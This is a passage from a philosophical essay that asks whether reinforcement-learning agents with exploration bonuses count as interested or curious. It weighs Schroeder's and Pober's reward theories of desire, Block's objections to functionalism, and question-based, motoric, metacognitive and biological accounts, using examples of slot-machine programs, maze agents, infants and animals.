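Timothy Schroeder's theory is more favourable to agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as the view that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, so a creature desires whatever it represents as a reward. Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, something whose nature science can discover. He argues that the brain's dopamine system is the common cause of the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts we associate with desire, and that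 this system produces a kind of unconscious learning. He concludes that desire is that learning mechanism, and that the actions and feelings are its usual effects.

If he is right, the agent in the three rooms plausibly desires to make progress, because its algorithm represents a fall in prediction error and uses that representation to change what the agent does. But by the same reasoning, an agent that learns from the score of a game desires points. On this theory, every reinforcement learner has some desire, and the bonus only adds another.

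The desire is also for progress in general. The agent would want the pendulum only as a means to progress, whereas a clock collector seems to be interested in the clock itself. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) helps here by proposing that to desire something is roughly for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. That prediction seems closer to the value estimate than to the bonus, and the agent has a separate value estimate for the pendulum room.

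The theories also disagree about an agent whose training is over. Suppose an engineer switches off all learning but leaves the policy unchanged. On Schroeder's theory, the agent no longer desires anything, though it behaves as before. On Pober's theory, it might still have desires if it kept its value estimates and used them.

Critics find Schroeder's theory hard to accept because it allows a creature to have desires even if it is by nature unable to move or feel. Such a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds, or being inclined to do anything about the weather. Schroeder can reply that discoveries about natural kinds often conflict with what people expected.

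A review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more specific objection. Schroeder reasons that to be rewarded is to get something one desires, that learning theory explains what reward is, and that it therefore explains desire. The conclusion doesn't follow if "reward" changes its meaning between the first step and the second. In ordinary speech, a reward is something that a person deserves or has knowingly worked for, while in learning theory it is whatever strengthens the behaviour that came before it.

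The objection is even stronger for agents than for people. In people, the dopamine system is linked to action, pleasure and attention, which is evidence that it has something to do with desire. The agent in the three rooms has only the learning, the resulting behaviour and an engineer's decision to call a number "reward".

### Block's objection

Block calls a theory of mind liberal if it attributes mental states to things that don't have them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that do. In 1978, he argued that functionalism can't avoid one fault without committing the other.

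He illustrates liberalism with a tiny theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes one say "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Lewis's method requires crossing out the words "pain" and "worry". Someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states connected in the right way. The machine would satisfy the resulting definition without being in pain.

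A program that plays slot machines can meet the coarse definition of interest almost as easily. For each machine, it stores how many times it has played, $N$, and its average winnings. It then plays whichever machine has the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average winnings} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose the program has played machine A a hundred times and won 0.5 on average, and has played machine B four times and won 0.3 on average. With the bonus added, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8, so the program plays B. If B's average is still 0.3 after 25 plays, its score falls to 0.5 and the program goes back to A. A new machine whose odds the program could learn got a high bonus, the bonus led the program to play it, and the bonus shrank as the program learned the odds. The program therefore meets all three conditions by storing two numbers per machine.

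A count bonus responds only to newness. A programmer could replace it with a learning-progress bonus by adding a few lines, but the program would seem no more interested than before.

The five-role definition excludes this program, at least if it requires all five effects. But the programmer could add three rules that make the program keep records of surprising results for longer, check promising machines more closely, and persist with a machine through a losing streak. The program would still be a short list of rules about slot machines. If it still isn't interested, the five-role definition is missing something too.

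Block also has an example aimed at functionalists who include much more detail. He imagines a billion people with two-way radios, each following one simple instruction. Together they control an artificial body for an hour, organized so that the whole system has the same functional states as a particular human being. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system. He has less doubt that a system with the right detailed psychology could believe or remember things, since those states seem to depend more closely on functional organization than feelings do. His example therefore matters more for interest if interest has to be felt.

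### Replies to Block

A functionalist can accept that the slot-machine program is interested in a thin sense. Lewis (1999), in *Should a materialist believe in qualia?*, takes a similar view of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He thinks nothing in a purely physical world fits the word perfectly, but some things probably fit it well enough. He also says there is no settled answer to how close the fit must be, and that the question may be partly political. Someone who wants materialism to look bizarre can call the materialist's qualia fake, while a more conservative materialist can say that qualia exist but are not quite what we thought.

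An enthusiast and a sceptic could agree on every fact about the program and still disagree about whether it is interested. Calling it interested because it fills a coarse functional role is likely to mislead, even though it isn't wrong. Someone told that a program is interested in a slot machine would expect it to notice details, remember them and perhaps enjoy playing. Saying that it has an exploration bonus conveys the same facts without raising those expectations.

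Another reply is that a state counts as interest only if it belongs to a rich enough mind. This is closer to how Lewis intended his method to work. The commonplaces about each mental state mention others, so he defined the words for them together, and in 1972 he wrote that they "stand or fall together". For example, an interested person who believes that the library has a book on clocks will go to the library, unless she wants to go home more. She may be bored if the book is too easy, or confused if it is too hard. The coarse definition leaves out these other states. The slot-machine program has almost none of them, so Lewis's full method gives no reason to call it interested.

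The agents in the mazes do only slightly better. Nagel would say that they have some knowledge, and Schroeder that they have some desires. But the reply doesn't specify how much more they need, and a strict requirement could exclude animals. In a study of zoo animals that Nagel describes, an Orinoco crocodile lunged at, pushed and bit every object the researchers gave it. It may have been interested in the objects, though its mind is very unlike a library user's. If interest requires a rich mind, no bonus alone could make an agent interested, whatever its formula.

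The remaining option is to refine the role until simple programs no longer fill it. Block considers a version of functionalism that takes its roles from scientific psychology instead of common knowledge, and he prefers it in some respects. Common knowledge can be wrong, and it leaves out many details. Few people would have guessed, for example, that being curious about one thing can weaken memory for a fact shown alongside it.

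But specifying the role in too much detail leads to chauvinism. Block imagines Martians who watch our films, read our novels and exchange scientific journals with us. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently inside, perhaps relying on memory where ours rely on calculation. He thinks it would be crude prejudice to conclude that the Martians had never enjoyed the films. It would be the same mistake to require human patterns of forgetting in a definition of interest.

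Even specifying the inputs and outputs is difficult. A definition of interest that requires eyes to turn towards a thing excludes creatures without eyes. If any inputs and outputs will do, Block argues, someone rich enough could arrange Bolivia's finances to match the functional organization of a person, and he takes it as certain that an economy has no mental states. He doubts that any description avoids both errors, though he presents this as a challenge to functionalists and not as a refutation.

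Someone who refines the role of interest should therefore add a detail only if a creature, even a Martian, would not be interested without it. It isn't enough that people have it, or that adding it excludes the slot-machine program.

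## What finer-grained accounts of interest require

Infants and animals are a good test of any detail added to the functional role of interest. If a seven-month-old is interested in a box that keeps opening, then a requirement she can't meet is too strict. The same is true of a rat exploring a new maze. Bees are a harder case, because some philosophers would rather deny that a bee is interested than give up a requirement. Most proposals for extra detail were written about curiosity, and they don't always apply to interest.

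### A question to answer

A child who wonders what is in a parcel wants to find out something she knows she doesn't know. Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, builds this into his definition of curiosity as a desire that has a question as its content and that only knowledge of the answer satisfies. Jane Friedman (2013) also argues that some states of mind take questions as their objects. Inan (2016), in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, adds that being aware of one's ignorance leads to inquiry only if it arouses curiosity.

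Whitcomb's main argument starts from children and animals. Philosophers usually think that a desire includes some concept of what would satisfy it. A thirsty person's desire, for example, includes the concept of drinking water. If curiosity worked like that, a toddler curious about what is in a parcel would need a concept of knowledge or something similar, which she may not have. Whitcomb concludes that her desire contains only the question of what is in the parcel. He also points out that people express curiosity by asking questions, just as they express beliefs by asserting things.

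An exploration bonus is a single number, so it doesn't show which question an agent has answered. Suppose an agent knows that a ball is under one of two cups, and that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Lifting a cup and looking at the coin each give an information gain of 1 bit, so the bonus is the same whichever question the agent answers.

The agent's beliefs come closer to containing a question. When a ball is hidden under one of three cups, the agent gives each cup a probability of one third, and these alternatives correspond to the possible answers to the question of where the ball is. An information-gain bonus requires beliefs of this kind, but an agent with a prediction-error or learning-progress bonus may have only a single best guess about what it will see next.

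*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* raises a difficulty for accounts like Whitcomb's. Curiosity can fade gradually, but a question seems to be either answered or not. If a rat pup in a new maze had the question "What is near here?", the first landmark it met would answer it, but the pup keeps exploring. One possible reply is that a question can be partly answered. In the cups example, the agent starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty and has 1 bit left after finding one cup empty. But for this reply to apply to the pup, its question would have to be more complicated, perhaps about which landmarks are enough to find its way around. According to the paper, it is doubtful that rats or bees can represent anything so sophisticated.

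To meet the requirement, an agent must also act because of its question. The agents in the mazes don't, since they estimate the value of rooms, not answers. An agent that plans by expected information gain might lift a cup because doing so would narrow down where the ball is. A language-model agent can put its question into words. The agent on the island plausibly acted because of its question when it threw a block on its way down to check a guess about why blocks flew so high.

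Whitcomb's condition that only knowledge satisfies curiosity is harder to meet. He compares a person who wrongly thinks she has the answer to a hungry person who takes a pill that makes her feel well fed. Suppose an agent thinks a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, and checks a thermometer it believes is right 99% of the time. If the thermometer reads "hot", the agent becomes 99% confident that the room is hot and earns 0.92 bits of information gain, even if the thermometer is broken. A learning-progress bonus does a little better, because it depends on whether predictions come true. But people also stop wondering once they are convinced of a wrong answer, much as the agent does.

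Whether bees have questions depends on what counts as having one. Before they start foraging, bees learn their surroundings by making exploratory flights around the hive. If having a question requires explicitly representing it, bees may well not have any. A defender could say that a bee's question is implicit in its looping flight, but then an agent that heads for rooms it can't predict also has an implicit question about what is in them.

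The requirement also suits curiosity better than interest. Whitcomb holds that to be curious about an object is to have questions about it, such as what colour it is. That seems right about curiosity, but someone watching fish in a tank can be interested without wondering anything in particular. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests that the two states may differ only in what the person has to do. People call someone interested when she only has to keep paying attention, and curious when she has to do something to find out.

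### Standing interests and values

In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Peter Carruthers also takes curiosity to be about questions, and he adds a condition to explain why people aren't curious about most of what they don't know. Nagel discusses his example of a park visitor who sees something moving in a tree and can't tell what it is. She goes closer if she cares about wildlife and walks on if she doesn't. Carruthers concludes that a person becomes curious only if she appraises her ignorance as relevant to her goals or her long-standing interests and values.

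Erdemli and colleagues include a similar condition in their model and combine it with a judgement about coping. A woman might want to know whether her husband is having an affair if she thinks she could leave him or repair the marriage. If she can't afford a divorce, she may be afraid to find out and may avoid the subject. In both cases she lacks the same knowledge, and it matters equally to her.

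None of the bonus formulas makes this distinction. A bit of information about the agent's only exit is worth as much as a bit about the wallpaper, and the weight $\beta$ raises or lowers both together. An engineer could add relevance by giving each topic its own weight:

$$\text{bonus} = \sum_k w_k \times \text{information gain about topic } k$$

If birds have a weight of 0.9 and cars 0.1, learning half a bit about a bird gives the agent a bonus of 0.45, while learning two bits about a car gives only 0.2. These weights would at first be the engineer's interests, not the agent's. But the agent could learn them, for example by raising a topic's weight whenever learning about it turned out better than expected. People's interests may grow in much the same way.

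The evidence that curiosity needs standing interests is mixed. Nagel asks whether a student who clicks a pen that may shock him is "something of a pen-fancier". She also describes rhesus monkeys that worked at a mechanical puzzle until they could reliably undo its six catches and levers in order, although they could see it held no food. Schmitt and Lahroodi hold that curiosity favours topics people already care about, but is largely independent of their interests. They count this independence as one of curiosity's main benefits, since it leads people to learn about things they would otherwise have ignored.

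A seven-month-old has hardly had time to acquire long-standing interests, but she does seem to start with some preferences. Infants pay particular attention to faces, their native language and anything that moves by itself. If such preferences are enough, infants and animals meet the requirement, but so does an agent whose engineer has given it a few fixed weights.

### Urges to investigate

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* leaves out the question and explains curiosity through the actions it prompts. Its account starts with a signal of ignorance. For example, a female chimpanzee hears the group's dominant male threaten a youngster. She expects him to win and takes no further notice. Then she hears the second-ranking male threaten the dominant one. Her brain now represents two possible winners about equally strongly, so neither prediction prevails, and a separate signal registers that she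 doesn't know who will win.

That signal of ignorance triggers urges to look, approach or sniff. The brain also predicts what each action would be like and what it would lead to, and these predictions seem attractive or unattractive depending on innate preferences and past rewards. The animal can then weigh investigating against its other options. A hiker who is curious about what a bear will do but also afraid of it has to compare the two feelings somehow. If the animal investigates and learns something, the learning is rewarding and also weakens the signal, so the urge gradually fades.

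The theory explains why people look at things they know will upset them, such as the aftermath of a car crash. The urge to look may be so strong that resisting it is unpleasant, as with an itch. The theory also explains how a child who started by grabbing and chewing things learns to ask questions. She hears her father ask what the little bear in the story will do, he turns the page, and she finds out. Asking then becomes one more action that tends to bring the reward of learning.

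Agents with exploration bonuses already do much of this. An information-gain or learning-progress bonus rewards learning, and value estimates lead the agent to investigate in expectation of that reward. Because the algorithm adds the bonus to the task reward, the agent can weigh exploring against a penalty, as the hiker weighs curiosity against fear. But most of these agents lack a signal of their own ignorance before they act. An engineer could provide one by having several models predict what is behind a door and feeding the differences between their predictions into the policy.

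Of the five ways of adding detail, appraisal in this motoric form requires the least of an animal. The animal doesn't need any concepts, so infants, rats and perhaps bees can be curious. But very simple programs also nearly qualify as curious. The slot-machine program's bonus for machines it has seldom played is a signal of ignorance, available before each choice, and the program weighs it against expected winnings. The program falls short because it has no automatic urges and learns only about odds, but it isn't obvious that adding urges would make it interested.

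### Feeling a need for information

Someone who lacks information may not notice, or may notice and not care. Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, propose that curiosity is a feeling that arises when someone has evaluated her own need for information and predicted how likely she is to gain something significant by exploring her surroundings. The feeling is metacognitive in that it concerns the workings of her own mind.

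Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that metacognition doesn't have to involve concepts or thoughts about thoughts. An animal could feel unsure and act on the feeling without any idea that it has a mind, so metacognition may be less demanding for an infant than it sounds.

Some evidence suggests that infants do so. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016), 20-month-olds pointed to where they remembered an experimenter hiding a toy. Some could also look to a parent for help. They did this mostly when they would otherwise have got it wrong, and so made fewer mistakes than children who had to choose alone. The result shows that they were sensitive to their own uncertainty, but not that they were curious, since they could have asked for help just to get the toy.

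Rhesus monkeys have given up juice to learn the result of a gamble they couldn't influence. According to Nagel, they gave up more when the result was more uncertain, and most when the odds were close to even. That fits the first kind of monitoring, though a monkey could also respond directly to the odds without monitoring itself.

Agents can, in a limited sense, monitor both their own uncertainty and what they would learn by exploring. They can measure the first by disagreement among their models and estimate the second as expected information gain. Bhaskara and Wang's critic does something close to the second by estimating how much error will remain after learning. Nagel also describes agents, built by Nick Haber and colleagues in 2018, that have one model of the world and another of themselves. The self-model predicts where the world model will fail, and the agents choose actions that lead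 there, so a forecast of their own ignorance guides what they do. But the world model can also fail because of noise, so predicting its failures doesn't amount to predicting learning. A plain surprise bonus involves neither kind of monitoring, and a learning-progress bonus measures only progress that has already happened.

Whether such an agent meets the requirement depends on what a feeling is. If a feeling is just a signal with the right causes and effects, some agents have at least part of it. If a feeling has to be a conscious experience, changing the formula can't satisfy the requirement, and nobody can directly check whether a seven-month-old has that experience either.

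*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts that animals have signals of their own need for information, but finds no reason to give feelings a basic role in explaining what animals do. On this view, the signals explain why people investigate, while feelings of curiosity help to explain what people report about themselves. The paper also argues that such feelings are probably less widespread among animals than curiosity is. That objection is fair if the feelings require some self-awareness. If Proust is right that they don't, the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

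### The role as psychologists describe it

One could also let psychologists decide what belongs in the role. Block calls this version of functionalism psychofunctionalism, and he prefers it in some respects.

The functional role of interest would include a preference for what is moderately hard to predict, mixed effects on memory and slight relief from tiredness. Erdemli and colleagues also include bodily changes, such as wider pupils when people are curious.

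Information gain and learning progress bonuses can both produce the preference for medium difficulty, but no bonus formula covers the rest of what finer-grained accounts of interest require.

A more complex agent could come closer to human interest. Suppose an agent has ten units of storage for two facts that arrive together, and normally uses five for each. If a high bonus makes it use eight for one fact, leaving two for the other, it would remember the interesting fact better and its neighbour worse, as people do. To imitate the effect on tiredness, an engineer would first have to make long computations tiring for the agent, and then make the bonus reduce how tiring they are. Raising the reward for hard work wouldn't be enough, because the work would be just as tiring.

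But it is hard to believe that an agent needs all this to be interested. Milyavskaya and colleagues found only a weak link between interest and fatigue. If a better experiment found none, psychologists would revise the role, and an agent that had failed to qualify could become interested without changing. A psychofunctionalist can reply that the agent had been interested all along and we had misunderstood interest. This reply is consistent, but it means nobody can apply the test with much confidence while psychologists still disagree about whether interest depends on two judgements or five.

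Most of these findings also come from adults who rated their own curiosity. Infants and rats can't do that, so researchers know much less about whether curiosity affects them in the same ways, though it may well have similar effects in some animals. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know*, point out that curiosity leads people to acquire information they can't use immediately but can store and recall later, and ask how far this is true of other species. If octopuses turned out to handle new toys without remembering them any better as a result, few people would conclude that the octopuses had never been interested in them.

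A psychofunctionalist could avoid this by including in the theory only what psychologists find across many species. But that would remove much of the detail that made it fine-grained and leave something close to the motoric theory.

### Living bodies and brain chemistry

Some philosophers and scientists think that no functional role is enough, however detailed. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program that simulates understanding doesn't understand, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth links conscious experience to how a living body keeps itself alive. Henry Shevlin notes in *Consciousness, machines and moral status* that others tie consciousness to particular brain processes, such as activity that loops back through the sensory areas of the cortex.

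These are mostly views about consciousness, so they bear on interest only if interest has to be felt. Someone could also apply the idea directly to interest, by arguing that animals explore because they have bodies to feed and protect, and that a creature with nothing to lose may have no reason to care what it learns. On that view, an agent whose bonus is a number in a computer's memory lacks whatever makes information matter.

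None of the three kinds of bonus meets a biological requirement, because changing the formula doesn't make an agent alive. Whether a richer agent could meet the requirement depends on the reason for it. If living tissue or a particular chemical is essential, no program can meet it. If the point is that an agent must work to keep itself going, a robot that had to find its own power and repair its own parts might partly qualify, even without an exploration bonus.

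Infants and other mammals pass any of these tests, but the more specific tests exclude some animals that seem interested. Octopuses have no cortex, so a theory of interest that required one would exclude the octopuses that passed plastic toys from arm to arm. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, the same brain mechanisms in primates respond to new information and to other rewards, but no data suggest that insects explore using mechanisms similar to those of mammals. Requiring mammalian reward circuits would therefore exclude bees for reasons that have little to do with their behavior.

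An account of interest that requires only a living body excludes no animal. But everything we are sure is interested is also alive, so we can't tell whether life is essential to interest or just something these creatures share. The requirement could be correct, but infants and animals are no evidence for it over a functional requirement, because they meet both.

### How much detail to include

Functionalists often argue that very different physical systems can have the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realization. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that multiple realization looks easy only because people describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. For example, we say that a person and an octopus are both hungry because both look for food, and we ignore how differently they do it. Then we compare their brains in detail, find them very different,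 and conclude that the same state has two different physical bases.

Bechtel and Mundale's point also applies to exploration bonuses, so an argument about them has to describe states and mechanisms at the same grain. Described coarsely, a curious person and an agent are both drawn to new information because they expect it to be rewarding. Their mechanisms are also alike at that grain, since both correct their expectations when a reward is better or worse than predicted. In fine detail, the mechanisms differ greatly, but so do the states, because the agent's bonus, unlike human interest, doesn't strengthen memory or make hard work less tiring. It would repeat the same mistake to compare the states coarsely and the mechanisms finely, then conclude that the agent has the very state we have in a completely different kind of brain. This doesn't show that the agent isn't interested.

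It also doesn't determine which grain to use. In *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), Shevlin calls the corresponding difficulty for consciousness the specificity problem. Theories of consciousness come mostly from research on people, and no animal or machine is built exactly like a person. One theory says that people are conscious of whatever the brain makes available to many of its systems at once. *The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post about Shevlin's paper, asks how much of the human arrangement a machine would need, and whether it would need memory for past events, planning or self-awareness.

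The post outlines four answers. Conservatives require a close match with people, liberals accept a loose one, incrementalists say a partial match makes a creature conscious to some degree, and rejectionists give up on applying such theories beyond people.

Infants and animals are evidence against the conservative answer for interest, and the slot-machine program is evidence against the liberal one. An incremental answer is attractive because it lets an infant count as more interested than a maze agent without drawing a sharp line. But it's easy to confuse how strong an interest is with how fully a state counts as interest. A commuter who glances at a clock is only mildly interested in it, but his state is as much a case of interest as the collector's. The maze agent's bonus can dominate everything it does, yet its state may only partly count as interest.

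Shevlin favours a version of the philosopher Jonathan Birch's approach to consciousness, which relies on a broad hypothesis about what consciousness does for creatures rather than on a complete theory. A similar approach to interest could test whether the five effects tend to rise and fall together. If an animal that explores a toy more also attends to it longer, works harder to reach it and remembers it better, a single state is probably responsible. In an agent with a bonus and a separate replay rule, an engineer can switch off either one and leave the other running. Experimenters could run this test on animals, infants and agents without first deciding exactly how each effect should work.

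Even so, there may be no single correct level of detail for an account of interest. Birch argues that, on one common materialist view, our concept of consciousness doesn't settle which of several properties it refers to, because the properties always occur together in fully conscious people but don't always do so in other animals. Interest may be similar. An adult interested in a clock often has questions about it, cares about clocks, wants to know more and remembers what she learns. Because these occur together in the people we learned the word from, our use of the word may never have settled which of them are essential.

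### Interest as an everyday concept

Kou Murayama, Lily FitzGibbon and Michiko Sakaki, who proposed the reward-learning framework in 2019, go further and argue that "curiosity" and "interest" are everyday words that people used long before anyone studied the mind. People formed these concepts loosely from how they felt, without being able to observe the processes behind those feelings, so there is no reason to expect everything we call interest to share a defining feature. Even a complete account of the processes wouldn't give us the correct definition, because the everyday concept is too vague to match any of them exactly.

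They recommend that scientists either stop using the two words or say which part of the process they mean, such as the rewarding experience of learning something. Scientists can then study how knowledge raises new questions, or how people come to expect information to be rewarding, without first agreeing on what interest is.

Some uses of the word are still better than others. "Toy" is an everyday word too, and probably has no hidden essence, but a doll is clearly a toy and a thunderstorm isn't. Lewis designed his method for everyday words, and it requires only that something fit the commonplaces well enough. Scientists have also discovered the underlying nature of some things we have everyday words for, such as water. So interest could still have a defining feature, even though we have no reason to expect one.

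Still, their argument changes what we should ask about an agent. If "interest" names what people make of their own feelings, then neither an agent that doesn't interpret itself nor a seven-month-old is interested. If it names the underlying process, infants have at least the beginnings of it, and we can check an agent for each part of it. An agent with an exploration bonus comes to expect reward from new information, as people do, but its knowledge leads to new questions only in a simple way. In the row of rooms, reaching one room makes the next one available, but the agent can't come up with a question that its prediction model doesn't already cover.
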